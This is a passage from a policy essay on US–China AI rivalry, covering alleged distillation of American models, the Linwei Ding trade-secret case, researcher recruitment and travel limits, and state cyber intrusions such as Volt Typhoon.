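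Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. This is more evidence than most hacking victims can offer. But Anthropic published no logs that outsiders could check, and it sells the product it says its rivals copied. Some of the 13 million exchanges about coding could have come from engineers using Claude to write software, although Anthropic says the pattern was unlike normal use.

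Reuters asked DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, about OpenAI's memo and got no immediate reply. DeepSeek had partly answered the charge in its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company wrote that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That is plausible, since such text is common online, but it does not address the accounts that OpenAI described five months later.

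The White House took the companies' side in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing China of distillation campaigns. He warned that foreign firms could release cheap products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The government also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an arrangement that The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls unusual. The same month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

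None of these measures would hurt a distiller much. If Anthropic closes an account, the reseller opens another. In the decision rule's terms, the direct cost *c* is close to zero, and the chance *p* that the US government would attack a Chinese data center over a breach of a company's terms of service must be smaller still. Distillation would therefore be about as safe for the distiller without a threat like MAIM.

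### The case of Linwei Ding

The Ding case shows how insider theft works and how hard it can be to tie it to a government. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he began moving confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022. He copied text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files describing Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a single supercomputer. The trade secrets he was charged with stealing did not include model weights.

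The Wire China, a business magazine, reported from the trial that Ding avoided notice by copying the text into notes. A member of Google's security team testified that this stripped out the author names and folder labels that the monitoring software looked for. The software records six million uploads and downloads a day. In December 2023 Google caught Ding uploading 66 more files, but an investigator closed the case after Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered the earlier uploads only at the end of that month, 19 months after the first one, when someone outside the company mentioned that Ding had presented his own startup to investors in Beijing.

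By then Ding had worked with two Chinese companies. In June 2022 a Beijing startup called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". An expert witness for the defense thought this was very unlikely to work with the documents Ding had taken.

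Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024, and by February 2025 he faced seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled in an earlier decision quoted by Courthouse News that the foreign government need not have ordered or sponsored the theft.

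In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, and accounts written that winter still describe him as convicted of espionage. But on August 20 Judge Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts. The seven theft convictions stand, though the defense pointed out that the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven, in a motion reported in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026).

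Ding had contacts with the Chinese state. In November 2023 he told the head of MiraclePlus, the program backing his startup, that Lingang Group, a state-owned Shanghai company, would invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus took part. He met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing and signed a cooperation agreement with a university in Sichuan. His presentation to investors listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, as a prospective customer. Around the beginning of December he applied to a talent program run by a district of Shanghai, writing that he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

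The order of events made the prosecutors' case difficult, because Ding finished the uploads in the spring of 2023 and the evidence of his interest in state customers dates from that September onward. They argued that he could have had the plan from the beginning. In a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria answered that he could hardly infer an intention in April from what Ding did in the autumn. Ding also downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, after he had shown interest in state customers, but the prosecutors had not argued at trial that the download was a theft.

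Chhabria noted in the order, excerpted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that no evidence tied any of Ding's colleagues in China to the government, and that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors also offered no evidence that he had passed the files to anyone. It is unclear what would have happened to the files if he had caught his one-way flight to Beijing on January 7, 2024, the day after the FBI searched his house.

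On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

On October 19, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three affiliates under an early 2023 law against trade secret theft. Prosecutors had alleged that Ding transferred seven percent of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It added, in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Beijing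 blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

So a theft that a court could not connect to the Chinese government still led to a dispute between the two governments. That matters for the trust dilemma because Washington may lose confidence in Beijing's restraint over something Beijing did not do. The response, a prosecution and some sanctions, was also much like what one would expect without any threat against AI dominance.

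The stability–instability paradox is about what governments dare to do, but the choice here seems to have been Ding's own. He stood to gain a salary of 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) at Rongshu, and later a company of his own. He worried about American law, telling an employee in China, "I won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now." Nothing suggests that he considered a conflict between the United States and China. The paradox could apply to a government that encourages people like him by paying for talent programs and not asking where applicants got their knowledge. But greater stability at the strategic level would change Ding's calculation only if it also made prosecution less likely.

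### How copying changes the race

Copying can stop a leader from breaking away. Suppose the leader needs eight months of AI-led research to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival will start the same stage nine months after the leader does. The leader will finish a month before the rival starts. If copying cuts the rival's delay to four months, the rival will be halfway through when the leader finishes, and the leader's dominance will be much less certain. A government that can stay this close by copying also has less reason to sabotage the leader.

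The leader can respond by going faster. If it drops some safety testing and finishes in five months, the rival has had only one month. The leader may also decide that a product its competitors will imitate within months is not worth selling, and keep its best model for its own researchers. Rivals could not then distill that model, because distillation depends on access. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

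However, withholding models and preventing their theft also reduce stability. Rivals can judge roughly how strong the leader is from a released model, but they have to guess about a hidden one, and Arnold worried that under MAIM governments would have to act on bad guesses. A trailing government that lost both the copies and the information would have more reason to put spies in the leader's laboratories and to consider sabotage. Better security against theft doesn't make a rival feel safer, but it is still probably worthwhile for the leader because it also keeps weights away from criminals and terrorists.

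The methods differ in how much they shift the race (*s* in the decision rule). A distiller can come close to the model it copies, but will find it hard to overtake the leader by distillation alone, because it can only learn from models the leader has already finished. Stealing the leader's weights temporarily closes the whole gap at once. If a government ever takes a serious risk to copy an AI, it will most likely be to steal weights.

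It is unclear how much copying has shortened the lead so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. The two estimates cover overlapping but different sets of models, since American companies also publish open models and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed.

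Neither figure shows how much copying contributed. Chinese laboratories also learn from published research, hire experienced people, buy or rent chips and make their own discoveries, and Epoch measures the combined result. We would need to know how far behind they would be without distillation, and nobody has observed that. The estimates also depend on benchmark scores and release dates. Training on another model's answers may improve a model's benchmark scores more than its performance in ordinary use, which was part of Kratsios's complaint, and an American laboratory that holds a model back for testing looks less far ahead than it is. In November 2024 Epoch estimated that open models lagged by about a year, but it used a different method, so we can't be sure how large the drop to three months was, let alone attribute it to distillation.

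Anthropic nevertheless says that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. It uses the claim to defend export controls on chips, arguing that observers wrongly credit the progress to Chinese ingenuity and conclude that the controls have failed. This may be true, but Anthropic supports the controls and doesn't estimate how much weaker the Chinese models would otherwise be. Distillation at this scale also requires advanced chips, as Anthropic points out, so a company that does it well must have access to some.

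### The 2015 pledge and the order of events

The two governments have tried once to limit commercial theft by agreement. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not restrict spying for national security. That summer, American officials had let it be known that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies.

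Thefts fell, but the pledge can't explain the whole decline. FireEye, an American security company, studied 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by groups that it thought were based in China. It counted around 60 in one month at the start of that period and fewer than 10 in a month at the end. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military, public exposure of the hackers, and the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. Some groups may also have become better at hiding. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that Chinese hackers attacked American technology and pharmaceutical firms in the weeks after the pledge, starting the very next day.

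The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the limits of the agreement, although he accepted that intrusions had dropped after it. The next month, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign that had reached more than 45 technology companies and continued into 2018. They said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security.

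The pledge would be a poor fit for AI in any case. It covers what governments do or knowingly support, so it would not clearly apply to Ding or to a private company that distills Claude. Because the same model can write advertising copy and help design weapons, either government could also describe stealing it as ordinary national security espionage.

The years before and after the pledge are still useful for testing the paradox. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal in March 2025, so the threat it describes cannot have caused the copying and stealing that came earlier. Chinese hackers had been stealing from American companies for well over a decade by then. Peter Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, pleaded guilty in May 2022 to stealing trade secrets, some of which he consulted while working for a Chinese startup, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former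 Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Ding made his first uploads in the same month. Even OpenAI's private complaints about distillation began in the weeks after R1's release in January 2025.

It could still make matters worse if a government adopted it. Accusations of distillation multiplied after March 2025, but by then there were much better models to copy, more companies were under commercial pressure to catch up, and American laboratories had started looking for distillation.

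The nuclear stalemate between the two countries predates the thefts and may have encouraged them, but it did not change noticeably between 2013 and 2018, while the number of break-ins fell and later recovered. Those years did bring sanctions, indictments and a reorganization of China's military, which suggests that the thefts responded more to penalties and to politics inside China than to any shift in the fear of war.

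## Recruiting researchers and restricting their travel

A laboratory can also get a rival's methods by hiring the people who developed them, which is usually legal. Hiring them also deprives the rival of their future work, which stealing copies of its files would not.

### What researchers take with them

Few people have trained a leading AI model. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, identified a little over 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. A copied model contains the result of such a group's work but little of the reasoning behind it. The researchers remember which ideas failed, how to mix the training data, and what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. If a laboratory has to test 20 ideas to find the one that works, and each test occupies its computers for a week, a recruit who already knows the answer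 could save it up to 19 weeks.

Some of this knowledge is hard to write down. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. AI research probably depends less on this kind of skill, since much of it consists of code that a thief can copy exactly. But the defense expert at Linwei Ding's trial doubted that a startup could rebuild Google's computing platform from documents alone.

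In 2025 Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Seven of the 11 recruits Meta named to its new superintelligence group that June were born in China, according to the New York Times.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Its founders started their company, Butterfly Effect, in Beijing in 2022. They released Manus in March 2025 and moved the headquarters to Singapore that July, according to a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*. On December 29, 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus. The companies gave no price, but press reports put it at $2 billion or more.

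Manus had no large AI model of its own and relied on other companies' models. Meta was therefore buying a product, its customers and the people who had built it, a team of about 100 according to eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition*. The purchase was closer to a mass hiring than to a theft of model weights.

The Chinese government said little about why it objected to Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus. In January 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, announced a review of whether the deal complied with the rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment, as China Daily reported. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to cancel it. Its one-line notice included no reasons, according to Associated Press' *China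 blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law."

In March the Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the NDRC had summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials then told them that they could travel within China but not leave it, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Both men had been living in Singapore. The foreign ministry's spokesperson said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

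Meta had already begun to absorb Manus, and one person briefed on the NDRC's thinking expected the order to serve mostly as a warning against similar deals. The person, quoted in a Financial Times report that The Decoder summarized in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, also saw the order as leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Meta nevertheless undid the purchase. Some of Manus's former investors bought the company back for $2 billion, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company, became its largest shareholder, a person close to Manus told Caixin for *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Manus resumed independent operations on September 1.

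On October 8 Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a $4 billion valuation. An unnamed source told Lianhe Zaobao that the limits on both founders' travel had ended, and Xiao was in Singapore when Manus launched its new version on September 28. The company is keeping its overseas headquarters there, but all 17 jobs it advertised on October 8 were in Beijing.

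The Chinese government thus kept a team that had already left, partly because two of the team's leaders came to Beijing when officials summoned them. If the reports are accurate, the government lifted the travel limits only after Meta had given the company up. This sequence suggests that officials used the limits as leverage, but a regulator might also keep executives in the country simply to question them. Neither explanation has much to do with the military balance between China and the United States. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the ban mirrored American export controls and investment restrictions.

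### Chinese limits on travel abroad

Most reports of travel limits on other Chinese AI researchers rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The Straits Times republished Bloomberg's main report, from May 2026, as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Chinese government has also published a regulation, but its terms are narrower than the practice those sources describe.

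| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Officials tell leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States | Press report |
| May 2026 | Some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, need approval before any trip abroad | Unnamed sources |
| September 15, 2026 | Ministries may stop a citizen from leaving China for breaking technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | Published regulation |
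| Late September 2026 | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval too | Unnamed sources |

China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and senior managers at state companies, but restricting staff at private firms is unusual. Bloomberg's sources said that officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. Neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to questions. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission, so the new measures seem to tighten an existing system.

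The September regulation cannot easily explain these approvals. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who analyzed it for Chinese companies, write that it applies only to someone who has broken a relevant rule, and that the government may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The authorities must also give written notice and reasons, except in matters of national security or criminal investigation. A DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule should therefore be free to go on holiday. 吳 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, treats the regulation as the legal basis for the limits on families. That reading is hard to reconcile with the regulation's text, because a spouse who goes on holiday has not exported anything.

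However, the national security exception gives officials considerable discretion. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (AFP, 2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, as saying that outsiders will learn how China uses its powers only "after there are cases of implementation." The reported approvals may also work informally, through instructions to employers, in which case the regulation would have little effect on them.

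The reported aim of China's travel restrictions is to keep technology from leaking abroad. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said the restrictions were hardly surprising, given the "sport star salaries" on offer in the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 Chinese officials also worried that the United States might have a traveling executive arrested and use the arrest as a bargaining chip. In 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and she was unable to return home for nearly three years.

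Travel limits can also drive people away. Engineers with international ambitions may leave early in their careers, before they become important enough for officials to stop them, and Chinese researchers already abroad may hesitate to come home.

### American visas and screening

The United States has mostly made it harder for foreign researchers to come, and has done so publicly. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that his department would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with ties to the Communist Party or in critical fields of study. Trump then took a more welcoming tone, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students.

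In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, if the worker was outside the country. The order was to last an initial 12 months. A rule that took effect in February 2026 gave higher-paid applicants better odds in the H-1B lottery, which should favor AI researchers over most other applicants. Consular officials began checking the social media accounts of foreign students in June 2025 and of H-1B applicants that December.

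A company that offers a researcher millions of dollars can easily afford the $100,000 payment for a new H-1B visa, but a university or a small startup may not be able to. Trump justified the payment mainly as protection for American workers rather than as a response to rivalry with China. It also went against the advice of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recommended making immigration easier for AI scientists. By contrast, China introduced a visa in October 2025 for young foreign scientists and engineers that does not require a job offer.

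American laboratories have also tightened their security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited the number of employees who could see its new algorithms and had installed fingerprint checks at some doors. These measures protect against someone like Ding, but they don't stop a researcher from resigning to work elsewhere.

### Where leading researchers train and work

MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, produced the most widely used figures on the movement of AI researchers. It studied researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It counted the country where they earned their first degree as their country of origin, then recorded where they worked.

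| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

By 2022 China was training many more leading researchers and keeping more of them, but the United States still had the advantage at the very top. MacroPolo treated authors whose papers the conference selected for oral presentation as the top 2 percent. Of these, 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China. American institutions also depended on Chinese universities, which had educated 38 percent of the leading researchers working in the United States, slightly more than American universities had.

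These figures predate the AI boom that followed ChatGPT, and they cover only researchers who publish. The most advanced American companies now publish much less of their research, so later counts of conference papers may miss many of their best people.

Some anecdotes support the fear that Chinese researchers are leaving the United States in large numbers. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* names two researchers who made similar moves, one from Japan and one from Oxford. The Carnegie Endowment provided better evidence in late 2025, when it traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had been working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were. These researchers had already settled in the United States, however, so their choices are weak evidence of what new graduates will do.

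DeepSeek also shows that a company can succeed with researchers who never left China. Of the roughly 200 DeepSeek authors whose careers Zegart and Johnston could trace, more than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Stricter American visa rules would not have kept DeepSeek from hiring most of its staff, and could help it hire more.

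### Whether the paradox applies

The paradox applies only where there is a risk of escalation, and hiring rarely creates one. Suppose a team of recruits is worth 28 to a state after salaries, as much as the stolen model in the earlier example, and a fight over AI dominance would again mean a loss of 200. If the chance that hiring leads to such a fight is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 0.2. A MAIM threat that eliminated this risk would make hiring less than one percent more attractive.

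The competition for German scientists after 1945 shows that states will recruit aggressively without a nuclear stalemate. American troops moved rocket engineers out of parts of Germany they were about to hand over to Soviet forces, and the United States eventually brought in about 1,600 German specialists under Operation Paperclip, partly to keep them from working for the Soviet Union. On October 22, 1946, Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 specialists, many with their families, and put them on trains to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did not test an atomic bomb until 1949, so neither government can have been relying on mutual deterrence.

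The Soviet government used force because it controlled the territory where the scientists lived, and the United States later did something similar to one of its residents. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, tried to go home in 1950 after the Army revoked his security clearance. American officials kept him in the country for five years. They let him leave in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China, and he went on to lead China's missile program. China had no nuclear weapons when he left either. His case also shows the danger of suspecting researchers because of where they come from, since the United States drove away a man who had worked for its military and a rival gained his skills.

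China's travel limits are also coercive, but they apply to its own citizens. They may deprive American companies of recruits, but they give Washington little reason to attack, so fear of escalation was probably not what kept Beijing from imposing them earlier. An effective MAIM threat might even weaken the case for the limits, because a state that cannot win the race gains less by keeping its researchers at home.

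A MAIM threat that governments only half believed could lead them to restrict their researchers' travel. A researcher who travels can reveal how close a project is to the red line by boasting at a conference or accepting a job abroad. He might also be in danger. Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists to slow Iran's program, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as a comparison for MAIM. A government that expected similar treatment of its AI researchers would want them at home. But keeping them there would also cut off informal contact between the two countries' experts, so the rival would know less about the project.

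The paradox would fit better if a state began detaining its rival's researchers. That would be a hostile act against the other government, and a state might currently avoid it partly for fear of escalation. China has detained American citizens in other fields. Washington says China has improperly held Min Zin, a political analyst, since June 2026, while Beijing says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law. No comparable case involving an American AI researcher seems to have become public. Even then, the obvious restraint would be the risk of retaliation in kind, because the United States has many more Chinese researchers within its reach than China has American ones.

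## Cyber intrusion between the United States and China

A government that breaks into a rival's computer network can keep quiet and deny it if the victim complains, whereas one that detains a rival's researcher has to defend the decision in public. The United States and China have spied on each other through such intrusions for about two decades, and the same techniques could be used to see inside a rival's AI laboratory. Scholars disagree about whether deterrence at the top level drives these intrusions or whether they would happen without it.

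### Working around deterrence

The political scientists Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke have done much of the work applying the paradox to hacking. In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), Lindsay argued that a cyber version of it limits the intensity of cyber conflict between the United States and China, while minor irritants multiply. He thought Americans exaggerated the danger because China could steal a great deal of data but struggled to use it, and because its government had left its own networks open to foreign hackers by putting censorship ahead of security.

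Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, explained why a rival would turn to hacking. When a threat blocks one route, a state has a reason to "design around" it. In 1940 the Royal Navy stood in the way of a German invasion of Britain, so Germany tried to win control of the air first and later sent submarines to attack British shipping. In their account, the United States used the Stuxnet malware to disrupt Iran's nuclear program without starting a war. Frequent hacking may therefore be a sign that deterrence is preventing something worse.

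The decision rule can represent this if the state can choose among several acts. The numbers are again invented. Each act has a value after direct costs (*g* − *c*) and a chance of escalation (*p*), and the last three columns show that value minus *p* × *D*.

| Act | *g* − *c* | *p* | *D* = 20 | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 3 | 0.001 | 2.98 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Arming a proxy | 10 | 0.02 | 9.6 | 8 | −10 |
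| Invasion | 30 | 0.5 | 20 | −20 | −470 |

When the loss from a top-level conflict, *D*, is only 20, the state invades. At 100 it arms a proxy, and at 1,000 it hacks. Hacking is worth slightly less at 1,000 than at the lower values, but the state chooses it because invading and arming a proxy have become too dangerous. Lower-level acts increase here because *D* rises, whereas in Jervis's form of the paradox they increase because *p* falls.

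### The test on Russian interventions

Gartzke and Lindsay tested this idea with J. Andrés Gannon and Peter Schram. *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon et al., 2024) studies the gray zone, hostile acts that a state deliberately keeps below the level that would bring open war. They built a formal model of two reasons a capable state might stay there. It may find small, deniable acts the most efficient way to get what it wants, or it may want to do more but hold back for fear of escalation. In the first case, the size of the threat would make no difference. If hacking were worth 40 in the table above, for example, the state would choose it in every column. To distinguish the two reasons, the researchers examined whether aggressors behaved differently where the threat was stronger or weaker.

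*Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022) compares Russia's actions against three of its neighbors. Estonia had been a NATO member for three years when its government removed a Soviet-era statue in 2007, and Russia answered with cyberattacks that flooded Estonian websites with traffic. Estonian police dealt with the attacks. Georgia was not a member, and in 2008 Russia openly sent in massed conventional forces. In Ukraine in 2014, Russia did something in between, seizing Crimea with disguised soldiers and backing separatists in the east. Across 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018, Russia also used milder methods against NATO members.

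The published conclusion is only that NATO's threat appears to restrain Russia "in part". That caution is justified, because the three countries differ in other ways. Estonia's dispute with Russia was over a statue, which was hardly grounds for an invasion whether or not Estonia was in NATO. Delafield and colleagues answer that Russia had more at stake in Ukraine, where it had a naval base at Sevastopol, than in Georgia, yet used less force in Ukraine. But Ukraine has more than ten times Georgia's population, so an open invasion would have been much harder with or without NATO.

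In January 2022, as Russian troops massed on the border, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues argued in *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* that Ukraine had become good at resisting the separatists and Russian hackers. This made low-level conflict a worse option for Moscow, they wrote, and might push it toward open war. Russia invaded the next month. One invasion cannot confirm the theory, since Putin had other reasons to attack, but it was the outcome they feared. If the same holds for AI, a laboratory that shut out foreign spies completely might lead a desperate government to consider harsher methods, while a government that did not much mind being behind would give up.

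### Cyber persistence theory

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think constant intrusion needs no such explanation. Their cyber persistence theory, set out in a 2022 book, starts from how networks work. The Carnegie Endowment's *New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (2022), the announcement of a discussion with them, contrasts the "Pearl Harbor-like" attacks that American strategists prepared for with the years of spying, theft and disinformation that came instead, which stayed below the level that would justify an armed response.

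Any network connected to the internet is always within reach of every other state's hackers, so rivals are in constant contact, according to a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defense research organization. All complex software has flaws that its makers don't know about, and every update can add more. Blocking an intrusion leaves the attacker with the same staff and tools to try another flaw, whereas an army that repels an assault destroys some of the enemy's tanks. NSI (2023), a set of briefing slides for military planners, concludes that a state cannot gain security in cyberspace by wearing its adversary down and has to keep taking the initiative. Slides on the National Academies website state, "Cyberspace is not a deterrence space."

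On this theory, a nuclear stalemate does not affect how common cyber intrusion is. Intrusion would be just as common between states that had no reason to fear each other, and threats against bids for AI dominance would do little to increase or reduce it.

The American–Chinese case cannot settle the argument by itself, because the nuclear stalemate has changed too little during the years of hacking to show an effect. Better evidence would come from comparing pairs of states that face different risks of major war. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, indicated that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had monitored the phone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. The United States had no war with Germany to avoid, so spying on that scale evidently does not depend on the threat of war, which favors persistence theory. *Nuclear Stability-Cyber Instability*,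 an essay in the Small Wars Journal, offers statistical tests in support of the link to nuclear stability. As with proxy wars, however, any such correlation is hard to interpret, because nuclear powers also tend to have the largest hacking agencies.

Fear of escalation seems to matter more for how destructive the hacking becomes than for whether it happens. The theory about networks explains why hackers are always inside them but not why they so rarely break anything. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in the first hours and spread software that erased data. They did much less against NATO members supplying Ukraine with weapons. The contrast is imperfect, because Russian hackers had already cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, although Ukraine was not a NATO member then either.

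Persistence theory has also influenced policy. In 2018 the Pentagon announced that its hackers would operate inside rivals' networks to stop attacks at their source. Lawfare's *A Deepening U.S.-China Cybersecurity Dilemma* attributes the change to the failure of earlier efforts and to threats the United States perceived from China. It also notes that a Chinese critic saw the change as aggressive. If each side sees its own intrusions as a response to the other's, neither has much reason to stop.

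### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments' security agencies disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had entered the networks of infrastructure operators in the United States and Guam, a Pacific island with large American air and naval bases. Microsoft called the group Volt Typhoon and thought it had been active since mid-2021. The hackers installed little software of their own on these networks. They logged in with stolen passwords, used administrative tools already on the machines, and hid their traffic by sending it through old home and office routers they had taken over. That December the FBI, with a court's permission, removed the hackers' software from hundreds of those routers.

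In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. They judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt equipment during a crisis or war, because its choice of targets was "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". One victim was the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found that the hackers had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days and had copied information about the layout and operation of its part of the power grid.

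China denied involvement. Its foreign ministry said in April 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang with no state backing, and a Chinese government center for computer viruses accused American agencies of inventing the threat to get money from Congress. The ransomware explanation is hard to believe because such gangs announce themselves to demand payment, while these hackers stayed silent for years.

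The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had privately linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning.

If the American account of Volt Typhoon is correct, the campaign doesn't fit neatly with either persistence theory or the stability–instability paradox. Persistence theory predicts that hackers will exploit their access continually, but these hackers mostly waited. The campaign also wasn't a milder substitute for a war over Taiwan, since its apparent purpose was to make the United States hesitate to join one, or to hamper it if it did. The paradox can still help explain why Beijing took the risk. Washington responded with public warnings and a cleanup of routers, which suggests that the Chinese government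 was right to expect no military response. A threat like MAIM played no part, since by the American account some of the intrusions date from 2019 or earlier, before MAIM was proposed.

A decade earlier, in a policy brief drawn from his article, Lindsay (2015) gave an example of inflated fears: a member of Congress had claimed that China had "laced the U.S. infrastructure with logic bombs", hidden programs that do damage on command. The agencies reported only access, but the claim looks less far-fetched than it did then.

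Officials and companies have assessed the campaign's success differently. An NSA official said in July 2025 that it had "really failed", because the hackers had wanted to stay hidden and the agencies had found them. Dragos reported in February 2026 that the group was still getting into American energy companies and that some victims might never discover the intrusions. Both could be true if the agencies found most of the old intrusions and the hackers moved on to new ones.

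Trade has restrained Washington as well. Another Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, broke into American phone companies and collected call records and some private conversations. According to the Financial Times, in December 2025 the administration dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the breaches in order to protect a trade truce.

### China's accusations against the NSA

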